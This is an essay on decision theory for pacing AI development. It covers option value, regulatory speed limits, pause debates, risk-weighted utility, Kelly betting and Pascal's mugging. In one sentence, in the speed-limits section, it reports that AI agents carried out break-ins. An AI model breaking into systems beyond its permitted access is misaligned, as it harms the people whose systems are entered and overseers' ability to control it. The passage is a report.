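### When better information favors a bolder start

Expecting better information later doesn't always justify more caution now, as Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). When people choose how far to go, and not just whether to go, the prospect of better information can favor either a smaller or a larger first step. Which it favors depends on how the value of going slightly further now varies with what people later come to believe. If that relationship is concave, better information favors a smaller step, and if it is convex, a larger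 one. If it is neither, there is no general answer.

The prospect of learning can justify spending money that can't be recovered. Suppose developers must spend 1 on a prototype before they can build a full system, which will be worth either +10 or −12 with equal chances. If they expect to learn nothing more, the full system has an expected value of −1, so they won't build it and shouldn't pay for the prototype. If they expect to learn the system's true value before committing to it, they will build it only if it is worth +10, so the prototype has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, ignoring discounting.

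*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) also found that some of the standard conclusions need modifying when development can be partial. In the simple models, benefits rise in proportion to the amount of development, so the best choice is always all or nothing. AI development has many intermediate steps. A government that expects reliable safety tests next year could reasonably allow more development this year than it otherwise would, as long as this year's systems can't cause a catastrophe themselves.

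### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

So far, the information has arrived whether or not anyone builds, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. Under dependent learning, people can find out only by building something, which strengthens the case for at least some development. Their example is an oil company that has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast to be worth extracting. In contrast, biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting any of it down.

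People who have to build in order to learn may not need to build much. In the two-period example, suppose a pilot at 1% of full scale would reveal the truth. The pilot has an expected value of 0.02, and completing the other 99% next period if the news is good adds 4.455. The total of about 4.48 is nearly as good as learning the truth without building anything, because a failed pilot loses only 0.06. If a small version could do the full damage, as some people fear with superintelligence, a pilot would not limit the loss.

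Economists who make different assumptions about how people learn have reached different conclusions about how quickly to adopt AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about the risk of misuse over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) that this learning doesn't depend on what regulators and firms decide. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, and usually slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because there is more to lose. Firms adopt too quickly if they don't pay for all of the damage.

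Joshua Gans builds on their model in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), but assumes that regulators discover harms only when people use the technology. This assumption generally favors faster adoption, because regulators then find problems sooner and can respond to them. The argument is stronger when adoption is reversible.

Which model fits better depends on the harm. Regulators probably have to see chatbots in wide use to learn how criminals will exploit them, and they can restrict a chatbot afterwards. Gans's argument is much weaker for a system that might escape human control, because the event that reveals the danger could also be the catastrophe.

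### Speed limits for a firm that knows more

People can learn about AI in both ways at once, and the company building it usually knows more than the government does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes these two facts in a model of how a regulator should steer a single firm.

In the model, the technology has a level, such as how far the firm has developed it or how widely people use it. The firm can raise the level in each period but can never lower it. Higher levels benefit society more if the technology is good and harm society more if it is bad. The firm and the regulator start with the same probability that it is good. Evidence then arrives as the level rises and as time passes, and some side effects may become visible only at a large scale and after a long wait. The firm sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more.

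The firm also bears less of the harm than society does, or gets more than its share of the gains. Suppose the next step would bring society either +10 or −10, and the firm would receive the full gain but bear only half of any loss. Society would want to go ahead if the chance that the technology is good is above one half, but the firm would go ahead at anything above one third. If the chance is between one third and one half, the firm would continue even though society would want it to stop.

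The regulator can use taxes, caps or other rules, but doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore judge each policy by its worst case, the combination of firm knowledge and preferences that would leave society worst off, and look for the policy whose worst case is best. They apply this reasoning only to the firm. The regulator still uses ordinary probabilities for whether the technology is good or bad, whereas a fully worst-case rule would ignore those probabilities.

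The best policy is a speed limit on the technology. The limit follows the path of levels that the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly and maximized society's expected payoff using only its own information. The firm pays no tax at any level up to the limit, but may never exceed it. The limit is adaptive, rising at a rate that depends on what the regulator learns.

Their Theorem 1 is that no policy has a better worst-case guarantee than this one. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case no policy can do better than direct control. The harder part of the proof is to show that when the firm knows more, society never does worse under this policy than under direct control. If the firm goes all the way to the limit, the result is the same as under direct control. If it stays below the limit, it expects to gain from holding back, perhaps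 because it has seen bad news or wants to wait for more evidence. Society suffers more from the harm than the firm does, so society gains from that caution too. In the numerical example, a firm that stops must think the chance of a good technology is below one third, and society would want it to stop at anything below one half.

A tax without a hard limit doesn't give the same protection. In their earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a danger they call "weak optimism", in which a firm gets just enough reassuring news to keep going when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Under a simple tax on research, the potential harm to society is unlimited. They think weak optimism arises naturally when disasters are rare and extreme, because each year without one makes the firm more confident.

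Regulators set the limit by calculating expected value from their own beliefs. The theorem doesn't specify how strict the limit should be. A regulator who accepted the three-state table and expected to learn nothing would set a limit that allowed the firm to build immediately.

Theorem 2 concerns whether the regulator will stick to the policy. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another would do at least as well in every case it considers possible and better in some. Many policies fail this test because the firm might change its behavior to influence later rules, or the regulator might rule out the possibility that originally justified a rule. The regulator might also lose its reason to carry out a threat once the technology has advanced. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit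 is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee against uncertainty about both the firm's knowledge and its preferences. Time-consistency is useful for governments because they can rarely bind their successors.

The main model treats waiting only as a way to learn. In practice, people can also use the time to make the technology safer. The paper covers this in an extension where a bad technology may become good over time, though this is less likely at higher levels. Both theorems still hold in this extension.

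A larger omission is competition. The model has one firm and no rival country that could overtake it, so slowing down never gives the lead to someone less careful. It also assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's level and enforce the cap. The authors leave open where to set the limits, who should decide and how to monitor compliance. They don't think the theorems show that AI needs a limit now. In their June 2026 version, they say a 2023 open letter's call for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this before OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins in July.

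### When the delay itself is irreversible

The argument for waiting depends on still being able to build later. As the OECD notes, the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, and Bostrom's main example is the people who die during a delay. In the two-period example, the discount factor can represent this loss. Waiting to learn the truth is better than building now unless the delay destroys more than 60% of the technology's value. This threshold is high only because the example has a 50% chance of a bad outcome and perfect learning. The three-state example has a smaller avoidable risk, so about six years of research cancels the whole benefit of waiting.

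A worse possibility is that people pause and never start again. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that current AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", in which progress would come only from gradually improving computer chips. The author considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

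Katja Grace argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026) that a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also objects to the assumption that people today must act because future people won't be able to decide for themselves.

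Many supporters of a halt don't want a permanent one. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and his co-author write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They reject the idea that the only options are to build them now or never, and want people to take the time to do it properly. This answers the charge that they are against the technology, but their intentions would not control what governments did with a ban after it passed.

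Grace's reply seems right about permanent stagnation. Even in wolajacy's account, chips keep improving, so building AI should eventually become cheap enough to need no investment boom. An international halt may also be hard to sustain because, as Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than large computing facilities. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the restrictions becomes more useful. Such leaks would be a serious problem, but a different one from permanent stagnation.

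Grace's reply is less reassuring for someone who counts only existing people, because a long pause could be nearly as bad for those people as a permanent one. Grace would be right that a 30-year halt was temporary, but at the example's death rate, more than half of the people alive at its start would die before it ended.

In the two-period example, waiting is better than building now unless the chance of never restarting is above about 56%. In the three-state example, even a fairly small chance of a permanent pause can matter. If two years of research would reveal the true state, pausing to do it scores about 30.7, against 28 for building now, but a chance of more than about 9% that the pause never ended would cancel the advantage. On the impersonal view, a permanent halt could be far worse, but so could extinction.

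People can make a permanent halt less likely by deciding in advance how a pause will end. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends conditional pauses, in which a company stops training more capable models but resumes if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. The company's researchers would work on alignment and products during the pause, so it would keep its staff. This reduces the risk of stagnation, but a company could end such a pause because its competitors kept going, even if it had learned nothing about safety.

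Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues especially for "building the brakes", or making it possible to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. This is close to what the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted. The ability to wait can be valuable before anyone uses it. In the two-period example, it raises the expected value from 2 to 4.5, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.5 to have it. People can also build the brakes without delaying the technology, so nobody has to die waiting for it in the meantime.

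Carlsmith thinks restarting safely would be harder to arrange than stopping. An international body that approved further development would need to evaluate each new system, which he expects to be difficult unless countries share algorithms and other secrets. Governments might therefore agree on a halt first and only later set the conditions for ending it. That would be the riskiest kind of pause for someone worried about stagnation, because new evidence that AI was safe would not automatically let anyone resume.

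## Giving bad outcomes more weight

In the three-state example, building now has a higher expected value than waiting ten years (28 against 25.65), but it also carries a 20% chance of killing everyone, against 5%. Many people would wait anyway. They are risk-averse, which means that they prefer a safer option to a gamble with a higher expected value. (Disliking a gamble because its probabilities are unknown is a separate attitude.)

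Expected-utility theory can explain some of this without a new rule. If each extra year of life adds less utility than the last, the possible gain from rushing shrinks. With square-root utility, building now scores 0.8 × √35 = 4.73, waiting scores 0.95 × √27 = 4.94 and never building scores 1, so waiting is best. Bernoulli's pauper reasoned the same way about ducats, and both Bostrom and Jones use curved utilities in their models.

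But someone might value every year of life equally and refuse the gamble because they think its worst outcomes deserve more weight than their probabilities give them. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, calls this risk avoidance to distinguish it from diminishing utility. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, by 50 to 49, but choosing the first seems sensible.

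A sceptic can answer that Sheila can't really value 100 sightings more than twice as much as 49. Her one choice can't show whether that is right, but in 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that no set of utilities for the prizes can explain.

### The Allais choices

A lottery has 100 tickets, and someone will draw one at random. The prizes depend on which gamble the player has chosen.

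| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, because B makes them rich for certain. They also tend to prefer C to D, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. A pays the same as B on the first 89 tickets, and C pays the same as D. On the other eleven, A matches C and B matches D. By the independence axiom, the first 89 tickets should make no difference to either choice, so anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C.

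The conflict is easy to see in utilities. Preferring B to A requires

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0)

and preferring C to D requires exactly the opposite. No curve for the utility of money satisfies both.

Defenders of expected utility have a reply that dates back to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Someone who chooses A and draws ticket 100 will know that they gave up a certain million. If that regret is part of the outcome, getting nothing is worse under A than under C, and the usual choices are consistent with expected utility. People plausibly do feel such regret, but if any feeling about a gamble can count as part of its outcome, the theory rules out very few choices.

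### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak instead proposed a different rule, in 2013. A person's choices depend on their utilities, their probabilities and a function r that represents their attitude to risk. If the outcomes of an option run from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

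where P₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as u₂, and so on. The calculation starts from the worst outcome, which the person is sure to equal or beat, and then adds each possible improvement. The function r decides how much a given chance of an improvement counts. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and if r(p) = p the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so the worse outcomes get more of the weight.

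This rule allows the usual Allais choices. If r(p) = p² and utility is the square root of the prize in millions, B scores higher than A (1 against 0.992) and C scores higher than D (0.022 against 0.012).

In the three-state example, each option that involves building has only two outcomes, so the formula reduces to r(0.8) × 35 for building now and r(0.95) × 27 for waiting. The table uses r(p) = pᵏ, where a higher k means more risk avoidance.

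| Weighting | Build now | Wait ten years | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (expected value) | 28 | 25.65 | 1 |
| k = 2 | 22.4 | 24.4 | 1 |
| k = 2.6 | 19.6 | 23.6 | 1 |

Waiting becomes better than building now when k is about 1.5. Someone with that attitude would be equally happy with a certain 35 units of something good or an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is not especially cautious. The last row is close to the most risk-avoidant attitude that Buchak considers reasonable, in which a person gives the worse half of the outcomes five times as much weight as the better half.

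Never building is the best option only when k is above about 64. A person that cautious would take a certain 4 units over a 95% chance of 100. Moderate risk aversion therefore supports delaying the technology but not giving it up, because a future without it has so little value in the table. Still, risk-weighting lowers the level of risk at which people should give up the technology. An expected-value maximiser would prefer waiting to never building unless the risk remaining after the wait was above 96%. With k = 2.6, that limit falls to about 72%.

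### Choosing for other people

If reasonable people can have different attitudes to risk, a government needs to know whose attitude to use. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) argues that climate policy should give more weight to the worse possible consequences. She thinks that when we choose for someone else, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

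One of Buchak's examples is an acquaintance with an injury that could be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but would make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave mild pain if the muscle is pulled and moderate pain if it is a spasm. She thinks we should apply ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely, because we can't be sure that the person would accept the gamble of using heat. Nobody knows the risk attitudes of people who haven't been born, so she concludes that choices which mainly affect them should be very risk-avoidant. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* presents this as an alternative to the precautionary principle, and one that still counts the costs of precautions.

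Pettigrew accepts part of Buchak's principle but thinks it goes too far. It forbids taking a risk for an acquaintance if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that they would reject it. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens are too cautious to want them. He would combine everyone's attitudes and give the cautious ones extra weight, but only where people might suffer harm. Where there is no such danger, as when booking a holiday for a friend, it seems fine to choose one that could be good or wonderful even if the friend would prefer one that is certain to be very good.

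### An argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew then shows that such a rule can have an alarming consequence. He imagines a donor choosing between two charities. The Happy Future Fund works to prevent human extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation works to bring about a peaceful and painless end to humanity. The argument for giving to the Quiet End Foundation has four premises:

- The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, when the donor applies it using some attitudes of their own and some that morality sets.
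- The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
- Donors should use their own probabilities and risk attitudes, provided these are reasonable, but their utilities should measure what is morally good.
- Given the present evidence, a moderately risk-averse donor who does this will get the highest score by giving to the Quiet End Foundation.

The last premise depends on a model with four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life.

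| Future | Value | Probability with no donation |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Either charity can change the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other outcomes rise or fall in proportion. By expected value, a gift to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion years of very happy life. But lowering the probability of extinction also makes the long miserable future slightly more likely. If r(p) = pᵏ and k is above 1.5, giving to the Quiet End Foundation ranks first, doing nothing second, and giving to the Happy Future Fund last.

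This result comes less from the extra weight on misery than from nearly ignoring the small chance of a happy future. At k = 1.5, the weight on the miserable future rises only from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million, while the weight on the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million.

In a second version of the argument, Pettigrew changes the third premise so that donors have to use the combined risk attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for the cautious. He supports this with the case of a lead hiker who is roped to seven others. She must decide whether to risk a dangerous section without consulting them. All eight agree on the odds and on how good or bad each outcome would be, but three would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. Since most people are risk-averse, even a donor who isn't might then have to support the Quiet End Foundation.

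Pettigrew isn't urging anyone to do this. He expects many readers to take the result as proof that something is wrong with measuring the good by total happiness, or with judging actions only by their outcomes. He says he doesn't know which conclusion to draw.

### Replies to Pettigrew

When he tested the model, the ranking stayed the same under large changes in the probability of extinction and in how much a donation can achieve. It is less secure if the happy future contains goods besides pleasure, such as art and knowledge. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks first if these goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good as he assumed.

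The ranking also depends heavily on the happy future being so unlikely. If its probability were 10% and the miserable future were still a hundred times less likely, the Happy Future Fund would rank first for anyone with k below about 3, which includes everyone within Buchak's limit. An optimist about the long-term future can therefore accept the first three premises and reject the fourth.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) point out in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that someone who accepts all of Pettigrew's numbers could still find a better way to avoid misery. They suggest working directly against the things that could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two projects reduce the chance of a miserable future equally, one that makes a good future more likely instead is better than one that makes extinction more likely, whatever the donor's attitude to risk.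 Pettigrew partly anticipates this by letting both charities also improve the odds of good futures. The ranking then depends on the details, and a donor with k = 1.5 soon switches to the Happy Future Fund.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that humanity could go extinct peacefully. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children. The realistic methods, such as war or a reckless rush to advanced AI, could fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors in the kind of future the donor feared.

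Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to use other people's risk attitudes. If an attitude to risk is only a person's judgment about how to pursue their goals, it isn't part of their interests, and others can promote those interests without copying it. Many people share the intuition that the hiker should turn back, but they think a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent would explain this intuition more naturally. They don't claim that such a duty exists. Their explanation also allows for giving someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, which seems fine even though the recipient might be risk-averse. Pettigrew has to treat this case as an exception.

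### Respecting each person's attitude

Mogensen accepts for the sake of argument that we should respect other people's risk attitudes, but denies that this leads to Pettigrew's conclusion. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would leave one of them with 11 and the other with 0. Total welfare is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so anyone who applies risk-weighting to the total will flip the coin. But if both people have the risk function r(p) = p², each values the flip at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would refuse it, so flipping the coin doesn't seem to respect their attitudes. Mogensen concludes that respect requires us to evaluate the gamble for each person before combining the results, whereas Pettigrew adds up welfare first.

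The order matters in the three-state example too. The score of 24.4 for waiting comes from averaging over the whole population and then applying risk-weighting. As with diminishing returns, the answer changes when each person is considered separately. Each has an 80% chance of a very long life from building now and about a 74% chance from waiting. At k = 2 these chances are worth 22.4 and 19.2, and everyone in the example would prefer to build now, however risk-avoidant they were. Real death rates vary with age, so a healthy 20-year-old would have about a 94% chance from waiting and would prefer to wait. Buchak's principle therefore supports delay much more on behalf of the young than the old.

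When a choice affects who will exist, evaluating the gamble for each person may be impossible. In the version of the paper published in 2024, Mogensen argues that a person who is never born in some of the outcomes has no level of welfare in them, so nobody can calculate what the gamble is worth to that person. He considers several ways round this:

- We could give nonexistence a welfare of zero. He finds this no more believable than the idea that logic has a temperature.
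- We could count only people who are certain to exist. He thinks this is reasonable, but it makes respect for risk attitudes almost irrelevant to the long-term future.
- We could calculate each person's prospects on the assumption that a particular population exists, and then apply risk-weighting across the possible populations. In one of his examples, this method lowers a gamble's score from 6.67 to 4.56 when the only change is to add a person whose life is worth living.

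Pettigrew replied that our choice of risk function is all we have to justify to the people affected, and that morality may settle the rest. Mogensen finds this unconvincing because, if two people share a risk attitude and both prefer the same option, saying that we had put their attitude into the formula would be a poor defence of choosing the other option.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh found a related problem. Suppose that a child born in your turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up risk-averse. A different child, born in your settled thirties, would be certain to have a merely satisfied life and would grow up risk-seeking. The cautious child's attitude would favor having waited and the bold child's would favor having gone ahead, so either choice would be wrong by the attitude of the child you had. The pace of AI would also affect who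 is born and perhaps how cautious they are, so a government that tried to base its decisions on future people's attitudes to risk could face the same puzzle.

Someone can still be risk-avoidant about the future of humanity for their own reasons. These objections only rule out the claim that they owe it to future people to be risk-avoidant.

### Unwelcome information

The standard objection to Buchak's theory is that people who violate independence can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off by their own standards. The player with r(p) = p² and square-root utility chooses B, the certain million, over A. Suppose she could learn for free, before choosing, whether the ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, A and B both pay $1 million. If it isn't, she would choose A, because it gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which she now values at 1.85, compared with 1 for B. Learning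 first therefore gives her the same gamble as choosing A from the start, which she thinks is worse than B, so she would pay up to about $15,000 not to be told.

Buchak answers that free information can be misleading. The news that the ticket is one of the last eleven would tempt the player into a gamble that could leave her with nothing, and a cautious person may reasonably want to avoid that. Another possible answer is that the player should choose a whole plan in advance and stick to it. She could then hear the news and still take the million, but she would have to act against her preference at that moment.

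Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case that is harder to explain in this way. Civilisations on two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias. The people on one planet have r(p) = p², so they think neither civilisation is worth the risk. They can end their own now or wait for technology that has an even chance of letting them prevent the other as well. If a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, acting now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, so they should act now. Yet waiting could only add to what they can do, and it carries no risk of misleading them.

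An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information, but a risk-avoidant decision-maker can have one, which could weaken the case for pausing to learn. This happens only when the information is partial, because someone who learns the whole truth can choose the best option in every state. In the three-state example with k = 2, learning the true state immediately would raise the best score from 24.4 to 29.6. Real safety tests give only partial information, so a risk-avoidant government could in principle prefer not to run one.

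### Repeated bets

Another argument people often make against maximising expected value is that anyone who keeps doing it will eventually lose everything. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable private wire and can bet on them at even odds. Suppose the tips are right 60% of the time. Betting everything each time maximises expected wealth, multiplying it by 1.2 with each bet. After ten bets, a gambler who started with $100 has an expected $619. But there is a 99.4% chance that the gambler is broke, and the whole expectation comes from a 0.6% chance of having $102,400. If the betting never stops, the gambler goes broke with probability one.

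Kelly asked what fraction f of their wealth the gambler should bet each time to make it grow fastest in the long run. If q is the chance of winning and p is the chance of losing, the growth rate is

G = q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f)

which is highest when f = q − p. Here that is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%.

An online introduction, *The Kelly Criterion*, uses a coin with the same odds, a starting sum of $100 and 300 plays. Betting $1 each time gives an expected profit of $60. A gambler who bets 20% each time and gets the typical 180 wins and 120 losses ends up with about $42,000. With the same wins and losses, a gambler who bets 40% each time ends up with about $48, so people can lose money by betting too much even when the odds are in their favor.

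All of this is consistent with expected utility theory. The Kelly criterion is the same as maximising expected utility when utility is the logarithm of wealth. Someone who valued every extra dollar equally would have strange values, but would be right to bet everything. Kelly accepted that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best strategy depends on how the gambler compares being broke with being rich. He also noted that a gambler who is allowed to bet only one dollar a week, without reinvesting the winnings, should maximise expected winnings.

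The economist Paul Samuelson insisted on this point in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted in 2011). He conceded that over enough plays, someone who follows the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up richer than "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But the chance of finishing ahead doesn't measure how much people win or lose, which they may also care about.

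Even over a long series of gambles, expected utility can depend mainly on unlikely outcomes. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, studied choices whose effects multiply over a long time, including population growth, where ruin means extinction. They found that for most utility functions, extremely unlikely runs of good or bad luck determine the best choice. With the standard utility functions in economics, lucky runs determine it if people are moderately risk-averse, and unlucky runs do if people are more risk-averse than that. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* takes no position on whether people should choose this way.

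Kelly's advice is also hard to apply to a technology that could kill everyone, since humanity can't risk only a fifth of itself and bet again with the rest. If we use logarithmic utility anyway, a single day of life can decide whether humanity should ever build the technology, and it shouldn't matter that much. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so in the three-state example building now and waiting are both infinitely bad, and never building is best. But if a catastrophe left everyone one more day to live, waiting would be best, scoring 2.65 against 0.93 for building now and 0 for never building.

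## Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

With logarithmic utility, the worst outcome can settle a decision however unlikely it is. The expected-value rule has a similar weakness with very good outcomes. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, even a tiny chance of a large enough payoff outweighs any certain good.

### The mugger's offer

Yudkowsky (2007) named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated powers, and even three arrows would give a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an expected-value maximiser must still weigh the small chance that the threat is real against the number of lives at stake. One common way to formalise Occam's razor gives a hypothesis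 a lower starting probability the longer its shortest description is. The stranger's number takes only six characters to write, so the number of lives at stake can grow far faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would let such threats override everything else. He would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he left the puzzle unsolved.

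Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells it as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more money the next day. Pascal refuses, partly because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will deliver them at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸. The expected gain from paying is

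10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal could have insisted that the probability keeps falling as the promise grows. If it fell at least in proportion, no promise would be large enough, but he would need a reason to be that confident about magic. He could also have said that keeping the wallet was just as likely to lead to some enormous good. That helps only if the two chances cancel exactly, because an expected-value maximiser will act on any difference. Giving bad outcomes more weight doesn't solve the problem either. With the risk function r(p) = p², Pascal's one in 10¹⁶ counts as one in 10³², and the mugger only has to promise more than 10³² days.

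Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good, and any chance however small, there is some finite payoff large enough to make the chance better than the sure good. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value is committed to this view. On the matching view about losses, people should accept any sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible one.

### Fifty thousand small trades

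Rejecting fanaticism is harder than the mugger example makes it look. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. He keeps making similar offers, each time multiplying the years of life by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

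| Trades made | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the expected years of life by 9.99, and it seems much too cautious to turn down ten times as much life because of a 0.1% risk. Yet someone who makes all 50,000 trades will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of these features:

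- Recklessness. Some tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than any sure good, so a long enough series of trades is worth making. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Timidity. At some point, a slight fall in the probability of a prize outweighs any increase in its size.
- Intransitivity. Each ticket can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

Intransitivity has a familiar cost. A person could make all the trades, pay the devil to return the original ticket, and start again.

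Recklessness causes trouble even for people who don't mind long odds. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 years of life if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 year to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. An expected-value maximiser would prefer this gamble to any prize it can give. If they won 1,024 years, they would want to exchange their winnings for another turn, and they could have predicted this before the first toss. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every reckless theory, using only transitivity and the principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case. They also show that reckless people would give up any finite good for any chance of an infinite one.

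Timidity has odd results when lives are at stake, though it may seem the natural choice. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to change it so that, in the cases where it would have worked, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time. This looks like an obvious improvement. The engineer then offers to multiply the larger number by ten again and reduce the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person who prefers the original machine has to say that one of the changes made things worse, even though each multiplied the number saved by ten in 99% of the cases where the machine worked and reduced it by one in the rest.

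### Limits and cut-offs

A natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility. This is consistent with all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and some common utility functions have such a limit, including the more cautious ones in Jones's model of AI and growth. If Pascal thought that no number of happy days could be worth more than a trillion times as much as one, the mugger's best offer would be worth 0.0001 of a happy day to him, so he would keep his wallet.

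The main objection is that people near the limit become absurdly cautious. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life comes very close to it, and that someone must choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra years add almost nothing to utility, so the extra second of misery can make the first gamble preferable.

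A limit on utility doesn't eliminate the preference for long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't rule out that earlier generations faked the records of a happy past. If the records are accurate, utility is already near the limit, and helping everyone alive adds very little. It can then be better to help a few people only if the records were faked, because there is much more utility to gain in that case.

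Another approach is to ignore very small probabilities. The question is how small. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview about discounting them, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. Condorcet proposed one in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, but thinks that reasonable people can choose different cut-offs. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is below all three. (A cut-off determines which probabilities people may ignore, whereas a risk ceiling limits how much danger an activity may create.)

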